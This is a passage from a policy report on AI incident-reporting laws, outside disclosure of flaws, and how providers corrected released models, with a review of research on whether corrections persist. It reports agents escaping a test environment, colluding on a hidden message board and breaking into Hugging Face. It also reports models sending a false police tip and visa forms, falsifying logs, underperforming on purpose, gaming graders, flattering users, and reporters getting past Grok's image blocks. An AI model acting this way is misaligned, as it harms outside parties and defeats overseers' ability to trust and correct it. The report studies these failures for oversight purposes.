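Other bills attach daily fines to different duties. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* summarises a House bill that would give designated developers seven days to report dangerous behaviour or a security failure. The penalty would be up to $2m per violation, and each further day would count as a separate offence. A report 30 days late could cost about $60m, compared with at most $1m for the same violation in California, however late the report was. The bill would also keep the reports from public disclosure, so companies could be frank with less risk of embarrassment, but nobody outside the government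 could see whether a flaw kept coming back.

An earlier Warner bill would fine companies at least $100,000 for each day their model remains available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The design is clever because a provider can stop the fine at any time by taking the model down. But the fine would punish failure to register a model and give the National Security Agency its weights before release, not failure to repair one. The same design could work for repairs if the fine ran from the date a correction was due.

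A House bill described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) deals only with containment. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The order would have a clear legal basis, but a regulator with no milder powers would have the same problem as the broadcasting regulator that can only take a station off the air.

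None of these bills had become law by early December. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A draft House bill would instead block state laws on AI development for three years. Depending on its wording, it could remove the deadlines in California and New York before Congress had set any of its own.

### Proposals for reporting flaws before they do harm

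Most of these laws rely on providers to report on themselves, usually after an incident. Researchers have proposed ways for outsiders to report flaws earlier. The most detailed proposal is *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025), by specialists in software security, machine learning, law and policy. They argue that AI providers lag far behind software companies, which have had working channels for outside reports for years.

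They recommend three changes. First, researchers would follow agreed testing rules and use a standard report that identifies the flawed system and gives enough detail for others to reproduce the problem. Second, providers would run disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws, including both safety problems and security holes, and would promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Third, a shared system would pass reports on to everyone affected.

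The last change addresses flaws that affect more than one company, which present laws mostly don't cover. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and a flaw in a model also affects the companies that have built products on it. SB 53 requires each developer to report incidents involving its own models to the state. It doesn't require the developer to warn competitors whose models may have the same weakness, and the developer might not want to warn them.

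Caution about such a system is justified because a detailed report also shows attackers how to exploit the flaw, and the more organisations receive it, the more likely it is to leak before they have contained the flaw. Open programmes may also bring in thousands of trivial complaints, which take engineers away from serious ones. The software industry manages both problems by sorting reports by severity and keeping the details private for a limited time, but AI providers have no agreed severity scale and may need longer to repair a flaw.

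The EU Code already contains part of the proposal. Providers that sign it must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, and may not retaliate against those who test and publish responsibly. Their disclosure policies must allow publication within 30 business days, or about six weeks, unless the systemic risk justifies a longer delay. This limit works a little like Google's 90-day rule, and may be the closest thing in EU rules to a repair deadline for a flaw that has not yet hurt anyone. But the Code sets no final date for flaws covered by the exception, which are the most dangerous ones to publish.

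In the US, Senator Warner has tried to build on the existing system for software vulnerabilities. The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, which he introduced in 2024 with the Republican senator Thom Tillis, would have encouraged voluntary standards for disclosing weaknesses in AI, according to an industry group quoted by Senator Warner's office (2024). His 2026 bill would add incident databases and update the government's processes for handling vulnerabilities. A public catalogue like CISA's would only partly suit AI flaws, because CISA can tell agencies to install a patch that the vendor has already written, while a flawed AI model might not have a fix yet.

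## What happened when AI companies fixed released models

No law sets a deadline for repairs, so companies have mostly chosen their own. In five well-known cases between April 2025 and October 2026, they usually contained the problem soon after noticing it, but published much less evidence that they had removed the cause. The last two cases arose in testing or internal use, but they are still informative because the models affected outsiders and the companies had to find a cause and prove a fix, as they would for a product on sale.

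### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI released and withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update in less than a week. The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and finished the next day. OpenAI watched users' reactions for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. According to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Tuesday that all free users had the old version back and that paying users would probably get it later that day.

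The company could move this fast because it had an older version ready. If the update caused the flaw, the rollback also removed the cause, rather than only limiting the harm. But it didn't fix the review process that had let the update through. By OpenAI's own account, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, so they had no score to support their impression, and OpenAI released the update anyway.

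A new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to the problem, since such ratings can favour agreeable answers. The user trial had a similar weakness, because people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly, which makes their ratings a poor way to detect the problem.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability even when user trials looked good, let volunteers try some versions early, and publish known limitations with each update. A drug inspector would call most of this corrective and preventive action. But OpenAI did not specify in its post what sycophancy score would stop a launch or when the new tests would be ready, so an outsider could not have checked whether it kept its promise.

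There was also reason to doubt that the old version was free of the flaw. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that in addition to the rollback, it would change its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. When it introduced GPT-5 that August, OpenAI reported that on prompts designed to draw out flattery, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6% with the new model. By that test, GPT-4o was still flattering users more than three months after the rollback. OpenAI wrote and ran the test itself, and the result is weak evidence about ordinary conversations, but most providers have given less evidence than this.

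### Grok's posts and Grok's images

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which also replies to people publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI deleted posts and restricted the account while it looked for the cause. On 12 July it apologised and blamed an update to the software around the model, which had been active for 16 hours. Old instructions in that update had led Grok to echo the extremist posts it was answering. xAI said it had removed them.

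If that explanation is right, deleting the instructions was a quick correction. But xAI had given a similar explanation two months earlier. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. It promised stricter review of such changes and round-the-clock monitoring of Grok's answers. Whether the July incident was a recurrence depends on how one defines the flaw. The offensive content was new, but for the second time a change to Grok's instructions had reached the public before anyone at xAI caught what it would do. An FDA investigator who found the same gap in a factory's procedures twice would probably cite it as a repeat violation.

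The images of January 2026 were much harder to stop. Users had been posting photographs of real people, mostly women, and asking Grok to show them undressed or in revealing clothing. On 9 January, the deadline Ofcom had set, image generation on X became available only to paying subscribers. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, X announced technical blocks that it said would apply to everyone, including subscribers. California's attorney general sent xAI a formal demand to stop on 16 January and gave it five days to show what it was doing.

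Nine Reuters reporters then tested the fix. They uploaded ordinary photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok for sexualised versions, telling it that the person pictured had not consented. In mid-January, just as the blocks were coming in, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In late January it complied with 29 of 43. Reuters found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing such images in large numbers, but the chatbot still made them in private conversations.

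The share of successful requests fell from 82% to 67%. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed between the two rounds, so the drop is weak evidence of improvement. The 67% success rate is strong evidence that the flaw remained two weeks after X announced its blocks, which agrees with AI Forensics' findings.

Part of the disagreement was about which flaw X had promised to fix. Its announcement mainly concerned what the Grok account on X would do with photographs of real people, and the blocks achieved a good deal by that narrow definition. But someone whose colleague makes a sexual image of her in a private chat would not think the problem solved, and neither would a regulator that had defined the flaw by the harm it caused. NHTSA avoided this ambiguity with Waymo by asking about every school bus its cars had passed illegally, whatever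 the reason.

### Two Claude models withdrawn and restored

In the third case the government acted first. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and the US Commerce Department restricted both on 12 June. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. By that account, the letter restricted who could use the models but did not require Anthropic to fix them. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined its legal basis, so outsiders had to rely on such accounts.

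Anthropic disputed that the security concern justified the restriction. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government in support of lifting it. They argued that the models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). They thought that withdrawing the models would hurt defenders of computer systems more than attackers, who had other tools. This objection would apply to many AI flaws, because a shutdown reduces harm only to the extent that attackers can't get the same help elsewhere.

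The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", as CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reported. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online worldwide the next day. The FDA does something similar when it lets a banned factory keep supplying a few essential drugs. A staged return limits the damage if a fix is bad, and it gives the provider some experience of real use before everyone has access.

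The published evidence for the fix was better than in most of these cases, since Anthropic gave a block rate for its new classifier and government researchers tested it. But it is hard to tell how much that evidence influenced the decision to withdraw the controls. In a statement quoted by Fox Business, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he was withdrawing them after an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Diversion is an export-control term for goods ending up with people who should not have them. A government could conclude that this risk was lower because the model was safer, because the company was screening its customers better, or because it now thought it had overestimated the risk.

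Politics may also have played a part. DW reported that Anthropic would cooperate with the government on a protocol for AI. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision to impose the restrictions and that the law did not require them to.

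The decision to restore access may have been right, but the case is a poor precedent because another provider in the same position could not tell from it what to submit. Anthropic's classifier might have been exactly what the government wanted, or only one item in a negotiation. By contrast, a drug company that reads an FDA close-out letter at least knows that the agency has checked the corrections listed in an earlier public letter.

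### A false police tip and 20 visa applications

The fourth case began in Anthropic's own tests, when the company asked one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026 the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and filled in the police tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. The site marked the tip as spam, and police never received it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

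A model under test had also sent visa applications to the US State Department, one in May and 19 in August. Officials said that none had entered the review process and nobody had broken into the department's systems, according to AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026).

These incidents overlapped with Anthropic's response to a more serious problem. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The tests should have run in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet.

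| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | A model submits the first visa application |
| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5 submits the false tip |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three break-ins during cybersecurity tests |
| August | A model submits 19 more visa applications; Anthropic finds a fourth break-in, dating from January |
| 31 August | Anthropic announces new safeguards for its tests |
| 9 September | Anthropic reports on a search of 481 million transcripts |
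| Late September | Anthropic discovers the unintended actions on government sites |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the Philadelphia police |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its findings and announces that it has suspended live internet access for internal evaluations |

The police learned of the tip 81 days after the model sent it (CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date of the notice). They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, and Anthropic then took one or two weeks to tell the police. A 72-hour reporting deadline would therefore have shortened the delay only slightly, unless the law also required companies to look for such incidents.

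Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, the stored records of what a model did in each test, and found three break-ins. Anthropic missed the fourth because it had overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed these tests in August while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, before METR had read any of them.

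The company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found all four break-ins again and no others of similar or worse severity. That result may have been correct, since Anthropic considers the later discoveries much less severe. But a search aimed at break-ins may rank other incidents too low to report, even ones most people would want to hear about, such as a form sent to the police in the name of a nonexistent witness.

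The safeguards announced in August also had a narrower target. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that monitors for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting onto the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Haiku 4.5 had done neither. Anthropic had deliberately given it web access and told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that those instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

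So the false tip had at least one simple cause, a missing instruction that the company could quickly add. But Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that, besides submitting sensitive forms, models ran commands on outside servers, accessed data that its owners had restricted, and got around limits on their own browsing tool. Anthropic attributes most of this to what it calls persistence, a model's tendency to work around an obstacle to its task when it should stop. Adding a rule about forms would not change that tendency.

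To address the deeper cause, Anthropic said it was modifying its training to "reduce the likelihood of further misbehavior", but it gave no target rate or date. To contain the problem, it switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". Because this condition concerns only detection, Anthropic could restore access even if the models misbehaved as often as before. That may be a sensible rule for a test, where the purpose is to catch bad behaviour, but it would be a weak one for a product.

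In December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that Anthropic had switched off "some" live web capabilities and narrowed access for models under evaluation. That wording leaves it unclear whether the full suspension was still in force. Outsiders also can't easily check the cases, because Anthropic withheld the names of most of the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

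Anthropic had not discovered the one visa application made in May, so it had not tried to prevent more before the number rose to 19 in August. This was a failure of detection, like a drug factory not noticing mould until the third contaminated batch. Counting the August applications as a recurrence of a fixed problem would give the wrong idea of how well corrections work.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

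The most serious of the five cases happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents. Agents got out of the test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They stayed active there for four and a half days. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 separate actions from its logs.

OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for a total of six days. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

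The right correction depends on what the agents were trying to get. If they had been trying to get only the answers, OpenAI could have stored those somewhere safer. If training has taught agents to find out what a grader rewards, they will probably look for it in other tests too, and moving the answers will not help. In either case, closing the message board would contain the behaviour without correcting its cause.

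The investigators could say much less about whether any fix worked. Nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. Redwood Research lists two important matters outside that scope, both of which OpenAI had described in a conference presentation: agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), on 19 July five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

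Containment was therefore slow in this case, at least inside OpenAI. The investigation did not cover who knew about the May message boards, and the right correction depends on the answer. Either staff had seen agents organising in this way and let training continue, in which case what happened in July followed from a failure to act on a warning, or nobody had seen it because the monitoring was too weak.

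Still, without Redwood Research and METR, the public would have had only OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where its report said otherwise. But a reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash, by law if companies would not grant it. The comparison is fair, because the board decides for itself what to examine when a driverless car passes a school bus, whereas METR had to negotiate what it could examine.

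California may find out more through the courts. On 16 November it sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over documents about what it knew in May and what it changed in August. But suing is a slow way to verify a correction, and a settlement could end the case before any of that information became public.

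The case also has some bearing on released models, because Redwood Research estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the agents' activity. Shortly before the attack, the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A tendency that appears in a company's tests may therefore already be present in a model it sells, even if customers' agents have fewer opportunities to act on it.

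### How quickly each company acted, and on what evidence

The table treats Grok's two incidents separately, because xAI handled one much faster than the other.

| Case | First known occurrence to containment | Published evidence of correction | Outside check of the fix | Did the flaw return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | 3 to 5 days | OpenAI's own score, published in August 2025 | None reported | Some flattery remained after the rollback |
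| Grok's posts | About 16 hours | xAI's explanation of the cause | None reported | Followed a similar lapse in May |
| Grok's images | Weeks, and only in part | X's description of its blocks | Reuters and AI Forensics, which both got past them | Never fully stopped |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Same day as the order | Block rate for one technique | Commerce Department centre | Unknown |
| Claude's visa applications and false tip | About five months | None; Anthropic was changing its training | None reported | Unknown |
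| OpenAI's agents | More than two months after the first message boards | None in METR's investigation | Outside METR's remit | Unknown |

Containment was quick in three of the six cases in the table, where a company or government noticed the problem within days and could switch something off or restore an older version. Grok's images are a clear exception, since X needed several attempts to contain the flaw even though it was public knowledge. Disabling image editing altogether would have been faster, but the company would have lost a popular feature.

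The responses in the two internal cases look quick or slow depending on whether they are timed from discovery or from the first harm. Anthropic suspended internet access within about two weeks of discovering the visa applications, but five months after the first one. Millions of people can see what a public chatbot does and complain the same day, but only the company can see what its models do in a test, and it may have hundreds of millions of transcripts to search. If a regulator measured containment from discovery rather than from the first harm, both companies would score better but have less reason to search.

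The second half of the claim, that evidence of correction is thinner, holds in every row, though to different degrees. Fable 5 has the best evidence, a figure and a government test, but the figure covers only one technique. OpenAI's August figure for GPT-4o covers a broader behaviour and shows that some of it remained. xAI's explanation of the July posts is plausible but came with no test. For the two internal cases, the public knows a good deal about what went wrong but almost nothing about whether the fix worked.

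Some of the evidence may be missing only because companies haven't published it. A company can test a fix thoroughly and keep the results private, either to avoid helping attackers or because nobody has asked for them. When outsiders tested the fix for Grok's images, however, it failed. Anyone can use Grok, so the test required only a few reporters, some photographs and access to the product. But outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's or OpenAI's internal evaluations without an invitation.

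These cases are not a random sample, so a failure rate calculated from them would be misleading. People remember incidents that were embarrassing or dangerous, and a flaw that a company fixed quietly and well would not appear here. The sample also favours flaws that somebody noticed early. Suppose ten flaws appear in January, and users spot five within a week but nobody finds the other five for two years. A researcher studying them in June would know about only the first five and would conclude that companies learn of their flaws very quickly.

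Disclosure also depends on how thoroughly a company searches for misconduct. Anthropic's count of break-ins rose from three to four when it searched more transcripts, and the visa applications came to light only after that. OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September, according to Fortune. Four of the five cases come from these two companies, partly because both now publish accounts of their own models' misconduct. A provider that never searched its transcripts would have nothing to disclose, so it would look safer than either company.

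## Experiments on whether corrections to a model persist

The Reuters reporters who tested Grok could see that the fix had failed, but not why. Researchers can learn more in a laboratory by deliberately giving a model a flaw, correcting it, and then looking for the flaw in places the correction may have missed. They know where to look because they know how the flaw got into the model, and a regulator seldom knows either.

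### Corrections that reach only familiar situations

Companies often train models on programming tasks that software marks automatically. A model can sometimes earn full marks by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests run. This is called reward hacking, and in November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that its effects can spread to other behaviour. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that had learned to cheat on these tasks also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to go along with their training. When training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

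Anthropic then tried to correct the model with ordinary safety training, using human feedback on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misconduct fell to zero in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent. For example, a model that had sabotaged 20 of 100 agentic tasks before the correction could still sabotage 14 afterwards. A regulator that tested the model only in chat would have concluded that the problem was fixed.

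Dubiński and colleagues produced the same pattern with much simpler flaws. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, one in five of which was poisonous, and every poisonous recipe contained fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user wrote about being bored on a fishing trip.

They also tried correcting a flaw after training had introduced it. They first trained GPT-4o on insecure computer code, which makes it give harmful answers on many subjects, and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation. Harmful answers to eight standard questions almost disappeared. When the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python code, the rate was about ten times higher but still only 0.41%, so the correction had helped a lot. Mixing good conversations into the insecure code data worked far less well. When insecure code made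 up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions but gave them 22.3% of the time in the code format.

Anthropic had more success with a method called inoculation prompting. While training the model on the programming tasks, Anthropic tells it that cheating is acceptable in this exercise. The model still learns to cheat, but it is less likely to learn to break rules in general. Dubiński and colleagues report that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% and that Anthropic began using it to train Claude.

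Jose and Stastny got a similar result with Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They used 103 programming problems with wrong tests, so that the model could pass only by cheating. The cheating models became broadly misaligned without inoculation, but with it they scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. In another replication, however, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

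Inoculation has two drawbacks as a remedy for a released model. It has to happen while the model is learning the bad behaviour, so a provider that discovers the flaw later would have to retrain an earlier version. The bad behaviour can also return in particular circumstances. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when they repeated the inoculating instruction after training. In another, even an instruction with the opposite meaning brought the bad behaviour back.

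Asking a model about its beliefs is a poor way to check a correction. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses in tests. The model then expressed this view when questioned and maintained it when challenged. They had hoped the belief would keep the model from becoming misaligned, as inoculation does. But when they trained it to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents.

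Teaching a model rules in the abstract has similar limits. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models on documents about a fictional shipping charter with seven rules, then on examples that applied only five of them. The models learned those five fully. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version not trained on the charter documents. A provider that corrects a few examples of a flaw may therefore find that the fix extends to other cases only about half the time.

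Filters and refusals can stop every case in a fixed test and still fail against people who adapt to them.

### Corrections that depend on being watched

A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study in which they trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. They taught the model to reason about written principles before acting.

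Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that some of the training at least doubled how often the model remarked that it might be in a test. This happened even though the researchers had removed examples containing such remarks from the training data.

To find out whether the model's remarks about being tested affected its behaviour, the researchers edited its written reasoning. The model took more covert actions when they deleted these remarks and fewer when they inserted them. Some of the good behaviour therefore depended on the model treating the situation as a test. Deleting the remarks did not eliminate all of the improvement, either because some of it was genuine or because other signs of the test remained.

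*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a follow-up OpenAI published in March 2026, examined how often o3 reasoned about graders or monitoring that the scenario had not mentioned. The table compares the released model with o3 at a late stage of capability training, before any safety training.

| Test | Misaligned actions, before and after | Reasoning about graders or monitoring, before and after |
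|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 95.2%, then 0.7% | 54.9%, then 2.7% |
| Doing badly on purpose to avoid restrictions | 1.7%, then 10.8% | 23.5%, then 54.5% |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | Not given | 62.1%, then 58.3% |

The correction looks excellent on the log test, but OpenAI offers two explanations for the result. The model may have learned either to behave well for good reasons or to avoid writing down its thoughts about graders. OpenAI was still working on a way to distinguish between the two explanations.

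On the second test, the model was more than six times as likely to do badly on purpose after the safety training as before it. A regulator that averaged the first two tests would have missed this, because the average rate of misaligned actions fell from about 48% to 6%.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the number of times a model remarks on being tested as a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, since it can do so without mentioning it. According to Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol remarked on being tested 16% of the time in samples from Apollo's assessment, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests or may just mention them less often. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* summarises the wider assessment, which found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models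 compared with it, though those models may also have recognised the tests.

Even when a model discusses a test at length in its reasoning, this does not prove that recognising the test affected its behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined models from the o3 line and found that their reasoning often moved back and forth between several ideas of what the test required. The researchers could rarely say with confidence that recognising the test had caused a particular choice.

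Testers with access to a model's internal activity can try a more direct method. Anthropic found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content, and suppressed some of them. The model then made fewer remarks about tests and, in some cases, misbehaved more. Outside reporters cannot do this, but the European Commission's testers can ask for the necessary access.

Researchers need to check any method for detecting unspoken evaluation awareness on a model already known to have it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes such a model, a version of Qwen3.5-27B that was trained to print a marker whenever it judged that it was being evaluated, and then trained not to mention evaluation in words. If a detection method misses the unspoken awareness in this model, a regulator has little reason to trust it on a commercial one.

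Further training under observation can make the problem worse. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding only monitored behaviour widened the gap between monitored and unmonitored compliance in models they had built with certain traits.

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) compares this kind of behaviour to the software some carmakers used to lower emissions during official tests. It recommends that evaluators assume some probability that a model is trying to detect the test. The comparison is useful as long as readers don't conclude that the provider must have cheated. Carmakers wrote their software deliberately, but a model can learn this behaviour from training that nobody designed to produce it.

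It is unclear how often this affects ordinary use. OpenAI's reviewers confirmed reasoning about graders or monitoring in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies they sampled, and the model did not show in any of the confirmed cases that it knew it was in real use. But a rare behaviour can still matter if it appears mainly when a model could do harm unobserved.

### Corrections that later training undoes

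Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a small number of correct examples was enough, even when they came from a different subject than the bad ones. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that stopping training early often prevented the problem. One model trained on insecure code had learned the task and was still behaving well at step 8, but became misaligned after 40 steps.

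A correction that takes little training may also take little training to undo. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), training on 40 examples sharply reduced a model's misalignment, but the researchers could misalign the corrected model again once they allowed for a difference in the length of their examples. They suspect that both changes are superficial and depend heavily on the data. *Persona Features* also warns that other kinds of misalignment may not be as easy to reverse as this one.

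Baines and colleagues tested how little contrary training it can take to reverse a model's behaviour. The model chose crews for a fictional shipping business, where the cheapest crew did not always satisfy the charter. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew also satisfied it. When they tested the model on choices where only a more expensive crew satisfied the charter, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the second stage with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

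Both versions of the model discussed the charter equally well and endorsed it at about the same rate. In a related experiment, some models quoted the charter word for word in their reasoning but still chose the cheapest crew. All of these models would have passed a test that only asked about the rules.

These experiments tested good behaviour that researchers had taught a model, which is not quite the same as correcting a flaw. But a provider that updates its model every few weeks could easily fail to notice that 2% of the new training examples work against an earlier correction. Customers can also weaken a correction by training the model further, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* notes that organisations routinely do such training for their own purposes without realising that it may compromise safety. A regulator that checks only the provider's version learns little about the versions customers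 have modified.

Flaws can be much harder to remove than corrections. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to behave badly only after a particular trigger, and the behaviour survived several kinds of safety training. Dubiński and colleagues think unintended flaws may persist in a similar way, because a model can learn both a general habit and one tied to certain cues, and ordinary corrections mostly remove the general one.

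The same doubt applies to unlearning, in which a provider tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model's weights. A model that stops answering questions on a subject may have lost the knowledge or may still contain it. A test for refusals would give the same result in both cases, so the regulator would also have to check whether the knowledge returns after further training.

### Repairs that worked, and what they cost

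Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide the most encouraging evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and revealing private information. The models they tried to fix were small, with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would propose a method, train the model for about half an hour on one processor, and receive a score on three to five public tests. The agents never saw the test questions and had no information about a further, held-out test. On that test, the model trained with the leading method did better than the untrained model for all ten failures.

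The scoring was designed to stop an agent from fixing one test and neglecting the rest. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

They then combined the shares into a geometric mean by multiplying them and taking the root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. A method that closed 40% on all three would score 40%. When the agents worked on only one test, their improvements did not carry over to others.

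The repairs reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. For sycophancy, the standard version of the system closed 23% of the gap in one run and 29% in another. The best methods kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and models repaired with them did better than the untrained models in almost all of the longer conversations used as a further check.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, and the agents' best methods beat all of those ideas on the seven failures the researchers worked on. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. The comparison was uneven because the agents could try about 150 methods and learn from each result, while the humans had up to eight hours to submit an idea they could not revise. The agents' speed matters to regulators because, if a flaw already has good tests, finding a promising correction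 may take days, and checking it may take longer.

Because repairs can have side effects, Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Several of the methods that people proposed failed this check. In runs aimed at fixing all ten failures together, the researchers also rejected methods that made the model refuse harmless requests more often or become more aware of being tested. They acknowledge that a method could still damage abilities they did not measure.

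Monitoring caught 39 cases of cheating by the agents among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. A provider facing a deadline would have the same temptation, so a regulator should ask how many times the provider ran a test before passing it. None of the methods involved in cheating was among the repairs the researchers reported. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some alignment work involves judgments that neither people nor AI agents can check reliably. If that work is automated, it could contain serious errors that nobody notices, leaving people confident in a bad fix.

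### Rules for accepting a repair

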